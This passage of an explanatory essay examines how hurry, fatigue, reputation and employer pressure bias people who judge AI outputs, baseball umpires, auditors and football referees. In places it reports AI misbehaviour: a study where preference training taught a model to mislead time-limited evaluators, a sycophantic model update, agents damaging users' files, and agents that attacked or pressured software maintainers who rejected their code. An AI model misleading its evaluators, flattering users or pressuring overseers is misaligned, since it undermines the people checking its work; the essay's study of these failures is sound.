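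The time limit clearly made people less accurate, though part of the drop comes from unfinished puzzles, which Shaw and Nave counted as wrong. The limit didn't make people more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed right advice less often, but the data don't establish that the limit's effect on how often people followed advice depended on whether the advice was right or wrong.

Even people with unlimited time followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm, the percentages in the table give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2 without a time limit and about −0.1 with one. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell right advice from wrong. Because participants had so little of this ability without a time limit, the limit could hardly reduce it.

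The pathologists relied more on the AI when they hurried, but the puzzle solvers didn't, probably because people who are short of time take the quickest answer available. The pathologists had the AI's number in front of them. The puzzle solvers had to open the chat, ask a question and read the reply while the clock ran, so their own first thought may have been quicker. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research whose results are also mixed.

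### When correcting the AI takes work

Rejecting an AI's label can be more tiring than accepting it, because accepting takes only a click, while rejecting may require the rater to find the right label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested in *Bias in the Loop* whether this extra work discourages people from reporting errors.

Researchers paid 2,784 online workers in the United States to check ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, using typical AI mistakes, and experts had already established the right answers.

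Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to reject it. Half saw three correct figures at the start, and the others saw three wrong ones. All workers were paid £1.95, and half could earn a further £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

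Workers who had to supply corrections reported fewer errors. They missed more of the AI's mistakes, as Beck and colleagues had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall, 68% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 66% for workers who didn't have to supply corrections, though this difference disappeared after adjustment for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. The paper's abstract mentions only the missed mistakes, which makes the requirement look more harmful than it was.

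The extra work seems mainly to have made the workers more reluctant to reject a figure. Because more of the figures were wrong than right, accuracy could rise only if the false-alarm rate fell by more than the rate of missed mistakes rose. Having to find the correct figure may even have helped some workers, since those who looked for it and got the same figure as the AI would have withdrawn their objection. But fewer false alarms would not justify more missed mistakes for someone overseeing a coding agent if one missed mistake could delete a database.

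The bonus had no clear effect. This may be because it was small and most workers could not expect to win it, but Beck and colleagues also suspect that people were already doing their best. The mistakes workers missed support this explanation. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could find only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. More effort would not have helped much with the second kind if they didn't understand the rules.

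The quality of the first three figures made no difference either, but workers who had expressed more doubt about AI and automation in a survey a week earlier missed fewer mistakes.

### Do money and extra time help?

Participants did better with incentives and feedback in another of Shaw and Nave's experiments. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and followed correct advice slightly more often. Their sensitivity, calculated as before, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 for the others.

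That is a large improvement in judgement, not just more suspicion. But Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which worked. Such feedback is also hard to provide for real ratings, because an employer who already knew the right answer would seldom need to pay a rater for it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which money alone helped. Participants with money at stake asked for the AI's advice less often and gave more correct answers, but those who could consult the AI still almost never said they didn't know. This complicates the idea that deadlines make people more open to social pressure, because if people in doubt take the AI's answer, an audience may have fewer undecided cases to influence, unless the audience disagrees with the AI.

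People who have more time may not always use it to check the AI. In the *Raising the Stakes* (2025) experiment, people with more to lose took longer over their decisions but tended to accept wrong AI advice more often, though that was a trend and not a firm result. In the emissions experiment, workers spent an average of about 55 seconds on a table, whether their verdict was right or wrong.

### Answers that persuade hurried raters

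In these experiments, the AI's mistakes were fixed in advance or came from a system not trained to please the participants. Preference training, by contrast, rewards a model for whatever raters approve. If raters have too little time to notice an error, training can reward the model for making errors harder to notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a model can learn to mislead evaluators without anybody intending it. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. Preference training made the model better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programming problems.

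All of the evaluators worked under a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much the limit contributed to the errors they missed. With an hour for each answer they might have caught them, or the model's arguments might still have convinced the evaluators.

The same problem later appeared in a major product, OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. The users whose ratings helped to train it had no deadline, so the problem can arise without time pressure. Training methods that reward answers for passing a program's checks avoid part of the problem, because fatigue and confident explanations don't affect a program that tests code. But such a program can't measure whether advice is wise, so human raters and AI judges still matter for open-ended questions.

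### Timers and test schedules

None of these experiments took place at companies where people rate AI for a living. Most of the evidence about those workplaces comes from workers' and journalists' accounts, not measurements.

The most specific account comes from the GlobalLogic rater working on Google's models, whose time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. Most people can read 500 words in two or three minutes, so most of her time must have gone on checking facts and deciding on scores, and a shorter timer would cut into that. The newspaper report that Casilli reproduces draws on interviews with ten of Google's AI trainers, who said that deadlines were getting tighter and that they felt the product was not safe for users. People who agree to talk to a journalist may be unhappier than their colleagues, but an employer could easily correct a wrong figure for the time limit.

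Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes similar complaints in an earlier Bloomberg report on people who rated Google's chatbot when it was still called Bard. They worked from complicated instructions and sometimes had as little as three minutes for an answer. Wen and colleagues also allowed their evaluators as little as three minutes, and those evaluators often accepted wrong answers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks were different.

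A contractor could test the effect of a shorter timer by giving the same answers to two groups of raters, one with 15 minutes and the other with 30, and comparing both groups' ratings with an expert's careful verdict. It would need to check the direction of the errors as well as their number, in case the hurried raters all favored answers that sounded confident.

People who test models before release have described similar pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time it gave them. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but now had days, sometimes less than a week, and one current tester called this reckless. The claims came from eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).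 Johannes Heidecke responded on behalf of OpenAI, saying it had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Both sides could be right about the facts. A larger team with better tools can do in a week what used to take months, so the number of days is a poor measure of thoroughness unless one also knows what the testers did in that time. But the testers themselves complained, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that they described the tests as less thorough and short of resources. Their testimony is good evidence that they felt rushed, but it doesn't show that a dangerous fault got through as a result. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update two weeks later but did not blame that failure on a lack of time.

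### Approving a coding agent's commands

People who oversee coding agents face a heavy workload even when nobody has set a deadline. Each request for permission interrupts them, and nearly all the requests are routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users approved 93% of requests, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%.

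A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are tired, since most requests are probably harmless. Three of Anthropic's other figures are more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse it. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

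That fall looks like fatigue, but the published description omits two facts needed to judge whether it is. The first is whether Anthropic chose the moment of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been people who clicked quickly from the start and would have missed more dangerous commands at any point. The second is how often testers refused harmless commands. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether testers got worse at distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones or became less willing to refuse any command.

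| Invented rate of refusing harmless commands | Sensitivity (d′) early in the session | Sensitivity after 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3% throughout | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| 3% early, 0.5% later | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In the first row, the testers lose most of their ability to recognise danger. In the second, they recognise it as well as ever but are much more reluctant to say no. A rest break might help in the first case, while in the second it might be better to ask people less often, so that they again take a request as a sign that something may be wrong.

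Interviews suggest that time pressure makes people review AI outputs less carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. It concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The practitioners were recalling their own behaviour, but few would have had a reason to invent carelessness.

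*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the command was approved automatically, so nobody looked at it. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. Reading such a request more slowly wouldn't help, because the relevant facts are not in it. The reports can't show how common such damage is, since users have no reason to report commands that went well.

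### Twice as much code to review

A large study of one company gives a reason to doubt that more work for reviewers always means worse results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted.

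| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

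This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that hurried people review code as well as unhurried ones. Much of the extra code went to automated reviewers, and often no human looked at it. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have given the same amount of careful attention as before and approved the additional pull requests without it.

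Reversals are also a coarse measure of harm, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They miss defects that nobody has noticed, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. When fewer people read the code, they may spot fewer problems and so reverse fewer changes. The share of changes that were reversed stayed low, but the number of reversals per developer rose by about 40% because there were so many more changes.

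The target could also have put reviewers under social pressure, because delaying a colleague's change kept down that colleague's count on a measure management had announced to everyone. The study by He and colleagues did not examine this, and one of its results counts against it. Changes written mainly by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, and reviewers wrote slightly more comments on them. If reviewers had been approving AI-written code to please their colleagues, one would expect faster acceptance and fewer comments. However, the delay may only reflect a backlog of work.

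In public code, people also review changes less often when those changes show signs of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so it seems to come from a minority who submit a great many changes. A project could start protecting its reviewers by limiting how much any one person may send them.

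Using an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily relieve developers who have too much to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that developers who used AI for reviewing had stopped struggling with the volume of review work, perhaps because those with the most to review were the most likely to adopt it. Of the developers it surveyed, 89% said they check whether the AI reviewer's comments are valid, which gives them another set of AI outputs to judge.

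## Does the standing of whoever is judged, or of the employer, sway the judge?

Judges may be more lenient with famous performers than with unknown ones for the same work. In football, top clubs seem to get more added time at home than weaker clubs do, but nobody can say how much time was right in any match. Baseball offers a better test of status bias because cameras record where each pitch went.

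### Star pitchers

When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate that runs roughly from the batter's knees to the chest. A pitch inside the box is a strike, which helps the pitcher, and a pitch outside it is a ball, which helps the batter. *Seeing Stars* (Kim and King, 2014) compared 756,848 of these calls from the 2008 and 2009 Major League seasons with the camera records. Umpires called 18.8% of the real strikes as balls and 12.9% of the real balls as strikes.

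Kim and King measured a pitcher's status by how many times he had been chosen for the All-Star Game, an annual exhibition game. Fans, fellow players and managers choose the players, and they are more likely to choose someone who has been chosen before, even if younger players are now better.

| | No All-Star selections | Five All-Star selections |
|---|---|---|
| Real balls that umpires called strikes | 12.8% | 14.9% |
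| Real strikes that umpires called balls | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.02 | 1.99 |
| Threshold for calling a strike (c) | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The first two rows are Kim and King's estimates for pitchers who are otherwise alike, and the last two follow from them. Umpires told strikes from balls about equally well whoever was pitching, but they needed less evidence to call a strike for a star. With the usual mix of pitches, a five-time All-Star gained about two calls in every 100. A home pitcher's odds of getting an undeserved strike were 7.8% higher than a visitor's, while each All-Star selection raised those odds by 4.8%.

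Kim and King tested whether All-Stars get more of these calls because they aim at different places, such as spots where a particular umpire tends to make mistakes. They divided the area inside and outside the strike zone into small regions and compared All-Stars' pitches with other pitchers' pitches in the same region, with the same umpire, type of pitch and count of balls and strikes. All-Stars still had 6.7% higher odds of an undeserved strike and 5.7% lower odds of having a real strike called a ball. The advantage was much larger for pitchers with at least five All-Star selections and indistinguishable from zero for those with only one.

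The regions have some width, so a star who reliably hit the better side of a region could still look favoured. The catcher's skill also affected calls, since a catcher can make a pitch look better by the way he receives it. But the stars' advantage remained after Kim and King adjusted for the catcher's skill.

### A useful cue or an unfair advantage?

It may be sensible for an umpire to expect strikes from a good pitcher. Pitches can arrive at more than 90 miles per hour, and the umpire often can't be sure where one near the edge of the strike zone went. Etan Green, who studies expert decisions, told Knowledge at Wharton that umpires can make more accurate calls by relying partly on what they expect.

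The evidence concerns the count rather than the player's fame. Umpires call a certain pitch at the top edge of the zone a strike half the time at the start of a batter's turn. They almost always call the same pitch a strike when the count is three balls and no strikes, and a ball when it is no balls and two strikes. At three balls and no strikes, the pitcher badly needs a strike and will probably try to throw one. *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires* (2017) quotes Green and his colleague Daniels as concluding that umpires combine expectations with what they see in a way that "approximates Bayes rule", the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence.

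Some of Kim and King's results suggest that umpires use fame in the same way, as a cue, more than they favor stars to win approval. Stars known for accurate pitching gained the most undeserved strikes, while stars known for being wild gained hardly any. The stars' advantage did not grow with the size of the crowd or the importance of the moment in the game, although one might expect it to if umpires were afraid of upsetting people.

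However, fame doesn't seem to be a cue that improves the calls. Let s be the share of a pitcher's called pitches that are real strikes. In the table, leniency towards a five-time All-Star adds 2.1 mistakes per 100 real balls and prevents 1.7 per 100 real strikes, so it reduces the total number of mistakes only if

0.017 × s > 0.021 × (1 − s), which gives s > 0.55

Only 33% of all called pitches were real strikes. Stars probably throw more strikes than other pitchers, but are unlikely to throw that many more. The calculation is rough because it applies average error rates to pitchers who may aim closer to the edge than most.

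Even if considering a pitcher's status did make umpires more accurate, it would be unfair to a newcomer who throws the same pitch as a star and gets a worse call. Under the rules, umpires should judge only where the pitch went. The advantage can also reinforce itself. Kim and King estimate that each undeserved strike raises the team's chance of winning by about 0.3 percentage points, and a better record helps a pitcher become an All-Star again.

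The evidence from baseball is mixed. According to Popular Science, researchers who studied South Korea's move to automated strike calls found signs that umpires had favoured star hitters, but no such signs for star pitchers.

### The name on an AI output

Raters who know that a famous model wrote an answer may expect the answer to be good. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks, including drafting a job application and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each participant saw a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. For a third of them, the page described a better model than the one they would use, and for another third, a worse one.

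Before starting the tasks, people who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close, even though the people with high expectations were using weaker models on average, since nobody can oversell the best model or undersell the worst.

The quality of the finished work depended on which model participants actually used, not on how it was described to them. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only loosely with those of human raters, though the human raters agreed with each other no better. Whether the model had met participants' expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their own work didn't. A strong reputation therefore makes raters favour a model at first, but also makes it easier for the model to disappoint them. A developer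 can avoid some of this by hiding the model's name from raters, unless they recognise its style.

Other experiments have compared human and AI authorship. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. People had written all the comments with AI help, but the researchers told each group something different about who wrote them.

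| What participants were told about the author | Rating of the flawed comments (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.40 |
| An AI | 2.53 |
| An AI with human help | 2.59 |
| A human | 3.35 |
| A human with AI help | 3.37 |

Sound comments scored about 3.8 under every label, but the human label made participants lenient towards flawed ones. It reduced the gap between sound and flawed comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity than the shift in threshold that Kim and King's figures imply. The AI label made little difference compared with no label, so participants weren't penalising AI. Participants who thought a human had led the writing finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less carefully.

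People would normally assume that a person wrote an unlabeled news comment, so it is unclear why labeling it as human-written changed their ratings so much.

Studies of creative work give mixed results. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people rated poems 0.81 points higher when told that named poets had written them than when told that an AI program had. But in *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that authorship labels did not reliably affect how 254 people rated a very short story, even though readers thought the "human" story had taken far longer to write. The poets' standing may explain part of the difference between these results, since the poems were credited to named poets and the "human" story only to a human.

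For advice and information, labels can matter less than the content. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found that an AI label lowered ratings of a text's emotional empathy by 0.21 standard deviations. But people rated AI-written texts 0.53 standard deviations higher in overall quality than human-written ones, regardless of the label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

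Using AI judges doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge each other's writing under true and false names. The name "Claude" tended to raise scores and "Gemini" to lower them. In one comparison, Claude's score fell from 60% to about 18% when its writing carried Gemini's name. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that tests with real names can't separate the effect of a model's reputation from that of a judge's preference for its own name. The three AI judges that Nahar and colleagues tested, however, were largely unaffected by whether a comment was labeled as human or AI.

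An AI can also earn standing with the person judging it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared advisers with a helpful record to advisers with a mixed one. People rated the helpful AI as more persuasive than the mixed one (6.0 against 5.3 out of 7), but a human adviser's record made almost no difference (4.5 against 4.4). The groups were small (53 to 78 people each). If the pattern holds, a person may be more likely to approve a bad request in the afternoon from an agent that has behaved well all morning.

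### Sounding like an expert

An answer's style can suggest authority even without a label. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, wrote financial advice in three styles: the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, the structured style of a certified planner, and the informal style of an online forum post. They kept the facts, figures and recommendation the same, and showed the advice to 285 Americans with the right label, a wrong label or no label.

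Without labels, people preferred the planner's style to the AI's on eight of ten measures, by up to 0.60 standard deviations. Correct labels added little to this preference. False labels could matter more. Labelling the AI-style advice "Expert" raised its overall quality rating by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no label, though that comparison was exploratory. False labels had no clear effect on whether people said they would trust or follow the advice.

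The planner's version explained its reasoning in a more structured way, which may have made the advice easier to understand and so better. Preferring its style is therefore not necessarily a bias. A rater makes a mistake only if the style makes the content seem more correct than it is.

There is some evidence of that mistake. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that a small group of evaluators from one institution relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations when judging AI answers. If raters reward these features, preference training also rewards them.

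A confident manner can also backfire. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly dismissed an AI's confident verdicts when those verdicts accused someone. People may want more proof before they act on an accusation, and sounding certain doesn't provide it.

### Superiors and clients

An employer's standing may sway raters and overseers more than a model's fame, because an employer can reward or punish them. Auditors are in a very similar position. The company whose accounts they check pays their firm and can replace it, and a partner in the firm supervises their work and influences their promotion.

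*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) reviews decades of experiments on how social pressure affects auditors. In one by Lord and DeZoort, staff auditors examined an account that contained a serious misstatement. They signed off on a higher balance when a partner instructed them to, but a colleague's advice to accept the client's figure had no significant effect. In other experiments, pressure from clients reduced the corrections auditors proposed, and partners required smaller corrections when their pay depended on keeping the client.

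But auditors who felt the most intense pressure from a client proposed larger corrections, and those who faced an intimidating client became more sceptical. Obvious pressure may warn people that something is wrong, so a polite request from someone they want to please could do more harm than a threat. Results on incentives were mixed across the experiments. In one, strong competition for promotion made auditors more cautious about an important client's accounts.

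Following a superior isn't always a bias. Auditing standards don't count a client's unsupported opinion as evidence, but they do treat a partner's review comment as a legitimate part of the audit. Similarly, a supervisor may properly correct a rater who is judging on the designers' behalf, but not one who is meant to report a personal preference.

Wang's own experiment put nine AI models in the auditor's place. When the client's finance chief asked for a lower estimate without offering evidence, the models lowered it in only 2 of 371 trials. Two of the models with freely downloadable weights, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, were much less independent of their own firm, giving its partner the lower estimate in 81 of 86 trials. When the client's finance chief also hinted at a job for the human auditor, most models referred the matter to someone more senior. An AI judge may therefore resist one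 kind of host pressure and give in to another. But Wang's messages were milder than the instructions in the older experiments and no people took part, so the results don't show that AI models resist pressure better than auditors.

### When the employer prefers the machine's answer

An employer can also pressure overseers by measuring how often they agree with an AI. In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length that an algorithm predicted. STAT relied on internal documents and former employees, who said that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said it used the algorithm only as a guide and based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each patient's plan.

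For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. A target that applied to an employee's average would leave more room, since a longer stay for one patient could offset a shorter stay for another. Even then, employees who thought the algorithm usually predicted too short a stay could not act on that belief and still meet the target. This is strong evidence that the staff were under host pressure, but we can't tell from it how many decisions they would have made differently without that pressure.

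Overseers may put the employer first even without a target to meet. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in 2025 in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants prioritized their company's interests over fairness.

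Those interviews suggest pressure from employers, but the experiment compared AI systems, not employers. The professionals may not have noticed the discrimination, which can be hard to see in a handful of cases. A better test would give overseers the same biased recommendations and vary only what they believed their employer wanted.

People who assess models inside the companies that build them have more to lose than freelance raters. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was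 how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job.

In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen whichever account is right, because colleagues react to what they believe happened. But there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI has changed a safety judgement as a result, so the case doesn't show biased judgement.

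### When the judged system answers back

An AI agent with internet access can respond publicly to a refusal. In February 2026, an agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under the project's policy on AI contributions. According to his post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. Outsiders could not easily tell how much the person running the agent had steered it. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model also pressured the maintainer of a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted.

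A maintainer in this position is like an umpire facing an angry player, but has less protection. A volunteer may have no rule against giving in to protests and no employer to enforce one, and an agent can keep writing with almost no effort.

Shambaugh did not give way, and he made the attack public. Maintainers who accept code to avoid a quarrel have little reason to announce it, so the known cases can't show how often this kind of pressure works. Researchers could test this by recruiting maintainers who agree to take part and sending them equally flawed changes. They would complain after the first refusal in some cases but not others, then compare how many changes were eventually accepted with and without a complaint.

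## Which changes to hiring, monitoring and disclosure reduced bias in sport?

Leagues decide who officiates, what the job pays, who checks the decisions and how much of this to make public. Many have changed these arrangements, so researchers can compare officials' decisions before and after. Bias often shrank after a change, but leagues tend to change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them helped.

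The measures also address different causes of bias:

| Measure | What it might remedy | Bias that researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and performance reviews | Approval-seeking and host pressure | Home bias |
| More officials | Cue use and inattention | Home bias and favour towards big clubs |
| Training | Cue use and stress | Home bias |
| Publicity about a bias | Inattention | Racial bias |
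| Cameras that grade calls afterwards | Inattention and approval-seeking | Racial bias |
| Central appointment of judges, published scores | Host pressure | National bias |
| Neutral officials | Loyalty and host pressure | Home bias |

Inattention here means that officials make quick calls out of habit and don't notice a pattern in them. It matters most for racial bias, which need not come from social pressure, since crowds usually don't want an official to favour his own race. National bias may arise because judges like their own country's athletes, but also because they depend on a national federation that wants those athletes to win. Changes that reduced racial or national bias therefore provide only indirect evidence about crowd pressure.

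### Salaries for English referees

Until 2001, referees in England's Premier League were amateurs who might earn a few hundred pounds a match and received little training. From the 2001/02 season, the top group earned £33,000 a year plus £900 a match. In return, they had to train, pass fitness tests and attend fortnightly meetings about good and bad refereeing. Assessors watched them from the stands, and club managers and the players' union reported on them. A referee who performed badly could be given fewer matches or lose his place on the list.

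Rickman and Witt (2005), in *Favouritism and financial incentives*, used added time to test whether home bias changed between the 1999/2000 and 2002/03 seasons. They left out the seasons in between because referees might have been anticipating the new system or still adapting to it. They used the First Division, one level down, as a comparison because its referees stayed amateur. The figures below follow from their estimates for matches with a one-goal difference.

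| Extra added time when the home side trailed rather than led | 1999/2000 | 2002/03 |
|---|---|---|
| Premier League | 31 seconds | 7 seconds |
| First Division | 6 seconds | 20 seconds |

The Premier League's bias fell by 24 seconds while the First Division's rose by 14, so Rickman and Witt put the effect of professional status at about 38 seconds. More than a third of that estimate comes from the rise in the First Division, which could easily be chance. In the Premier League alone, the 95% range for the fall is from roughly zero to almost a minute. Professional status probably reduced the bias, but its effect could be much smaller than 38 seconds.

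Rickman and Witt adjusted for each referee's usual behaviour, in case the league had kept its best referees and dropped the rest, and the result hardly changed. It is harder to tell whether the money mattered. They emphasise financial incentives, but the salary, the training and the assessments were all introduced together. A salary gives a referee a reason to be impartial mainly if he could lose it, which requires somebody to notice his mistakes.

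The threshold model of a doubtful call shows how pay and assessment might work together to reduce bias. If the referee gives a weight of 1 to either kind of mistake and 0.2 to the crowd's disapproval, he or she penalises a home player only when at least 60% sure. If a possible loss of salary doubles the weight of both mistakes, the threshold becomes (2 + 0.2) / (2 + 2), or 55%. The crowd's disapproval has the same weight as before, but now raises the threshold above 50% by only 5 percentage points instead of 10. This works only if the assessors care about accuracy. Managers' reports could have the opposite effect, since managers have a stake in the calls.

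It is also odd that the First Division's amateur referees showed so little bias in 1999/2000. Amateur status can't have been enough to cause bias by itself. Premier League referees may have faced more pressure for the new system to counteract, because crowds there averaged about 33,000, more than twice as many as in the First Division, and the clubs were richer and more famous.

Professional status did not permanently end home bias either. Some studies of later English seasons have not found it, but Békés and colleagues found it in five leagues, including the Premier League.

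### Two more assistants

A referee who sees an incident clearly needs the crowd's opinion less. UEFA placed an additional assistant behind each goal line in the Europa League in 2009/10 and in the Champions League a year later. Pierluigi Collina, a former chief refereeing officer at UEFA, argued that the extra assistants would let the other four officials concentrate on their main tasks.

In *Twelve eyes see more than eight* (2020), Albanese, Baert and Verstraeten examined 2,168 matches from these competitions between 2007 and 2014, about 30% of them without the extra assistants. They estimated the chance of a yellow card in each minute, adjusting for the score, earlier cards, attendance and the teams' relative strength. They didn't know which cards were correct, so they looked for bias indirectly. If crowds influence referees, home sides should get more cards and visitors fewer in stadiums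 where a running track keeps spectators at a distance. And if referees favour big clubs, a team should get more cards when its opponent comes from one of Europe's five leading leagues.

All of these patterns were present before the change, and none was statistically significant afterwards. That doesn't prove the assistants removed the bias, because a pattern can go from just significant to not significant without changing much. A better test is whether the change was larger than chance would produce. Albanese and colleagues tested four changes, two in home bias and two in bias towards big clubs. All four were in the expected direction, but only the change in visitors' cards in stadiums with a track was statistically significant, and only narrowly. With four independent tests, at least one would produce a result that strong by chance about one time in six.

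The home-bias comparisons also depend on whether stadiums have running tracks, which was unreliable evidence in Germany. However, Albanese and colleagues found no earlier downward trend in bias. The Europa League changed its group stage when it introduced the assistants, but the results were similar for the Champions League alone.

Referees gave more yellow cards to both sides once they had the extra help, probably because the officials were noticing more offences. In stadiums without a track, the estimates imply a rise of roughly 18% for home sides and 7% for visitors. A fall in home bias could explain the larger rise for home sides, but so could rougher play by those sides in the later seasons.

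If the assistants did help, it may have been because they gave the referee better information. It may also have been because they were colleagues with a close view of the incident, who would know if the referee had given way to the crowd. Adding assistants provides both a better view, which would help if the first explanation is right, and a well-informed witness, which would help if the second is.

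### Does training help?

Home advantage in English football fell from about 0.64 goals a match in the late 1940s to about 0.28 in the 2010s. Alan Nevill, who led the videotape experiment on crowd noise, attributes much of the decline to better referee training, but his only evidence is that both happened over the same period. University of Wolverhampton's *Referees less influenced by the home crowd, research suggests* (2013) lists other possible causes, including easier travel and television coverage, which could have reduced home advantage without any change in refereeing.

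Cards are a more direct measure of what referees do. Nevill, Pearson and Webb (2022), in *No Crowds, No Home Advantage in Football during the COVID-19 Season*, compared the 2020/21 season, when almost all matches took place without spectators, with the ten seasons before it. Their counts of yellow cards give these shares for visiting sides:

| Visitors' share of yellow cards | Ten seasons with crowds | Season without crowds |
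|---|---|---|
| Premier League | 54.2% | 50.5% |
| Second tier (Championship) | 55.4% | 49.9% |
| Third tier | 55.8% | 48.8% |
| Fourth tier | 55.5% | 49.5% |

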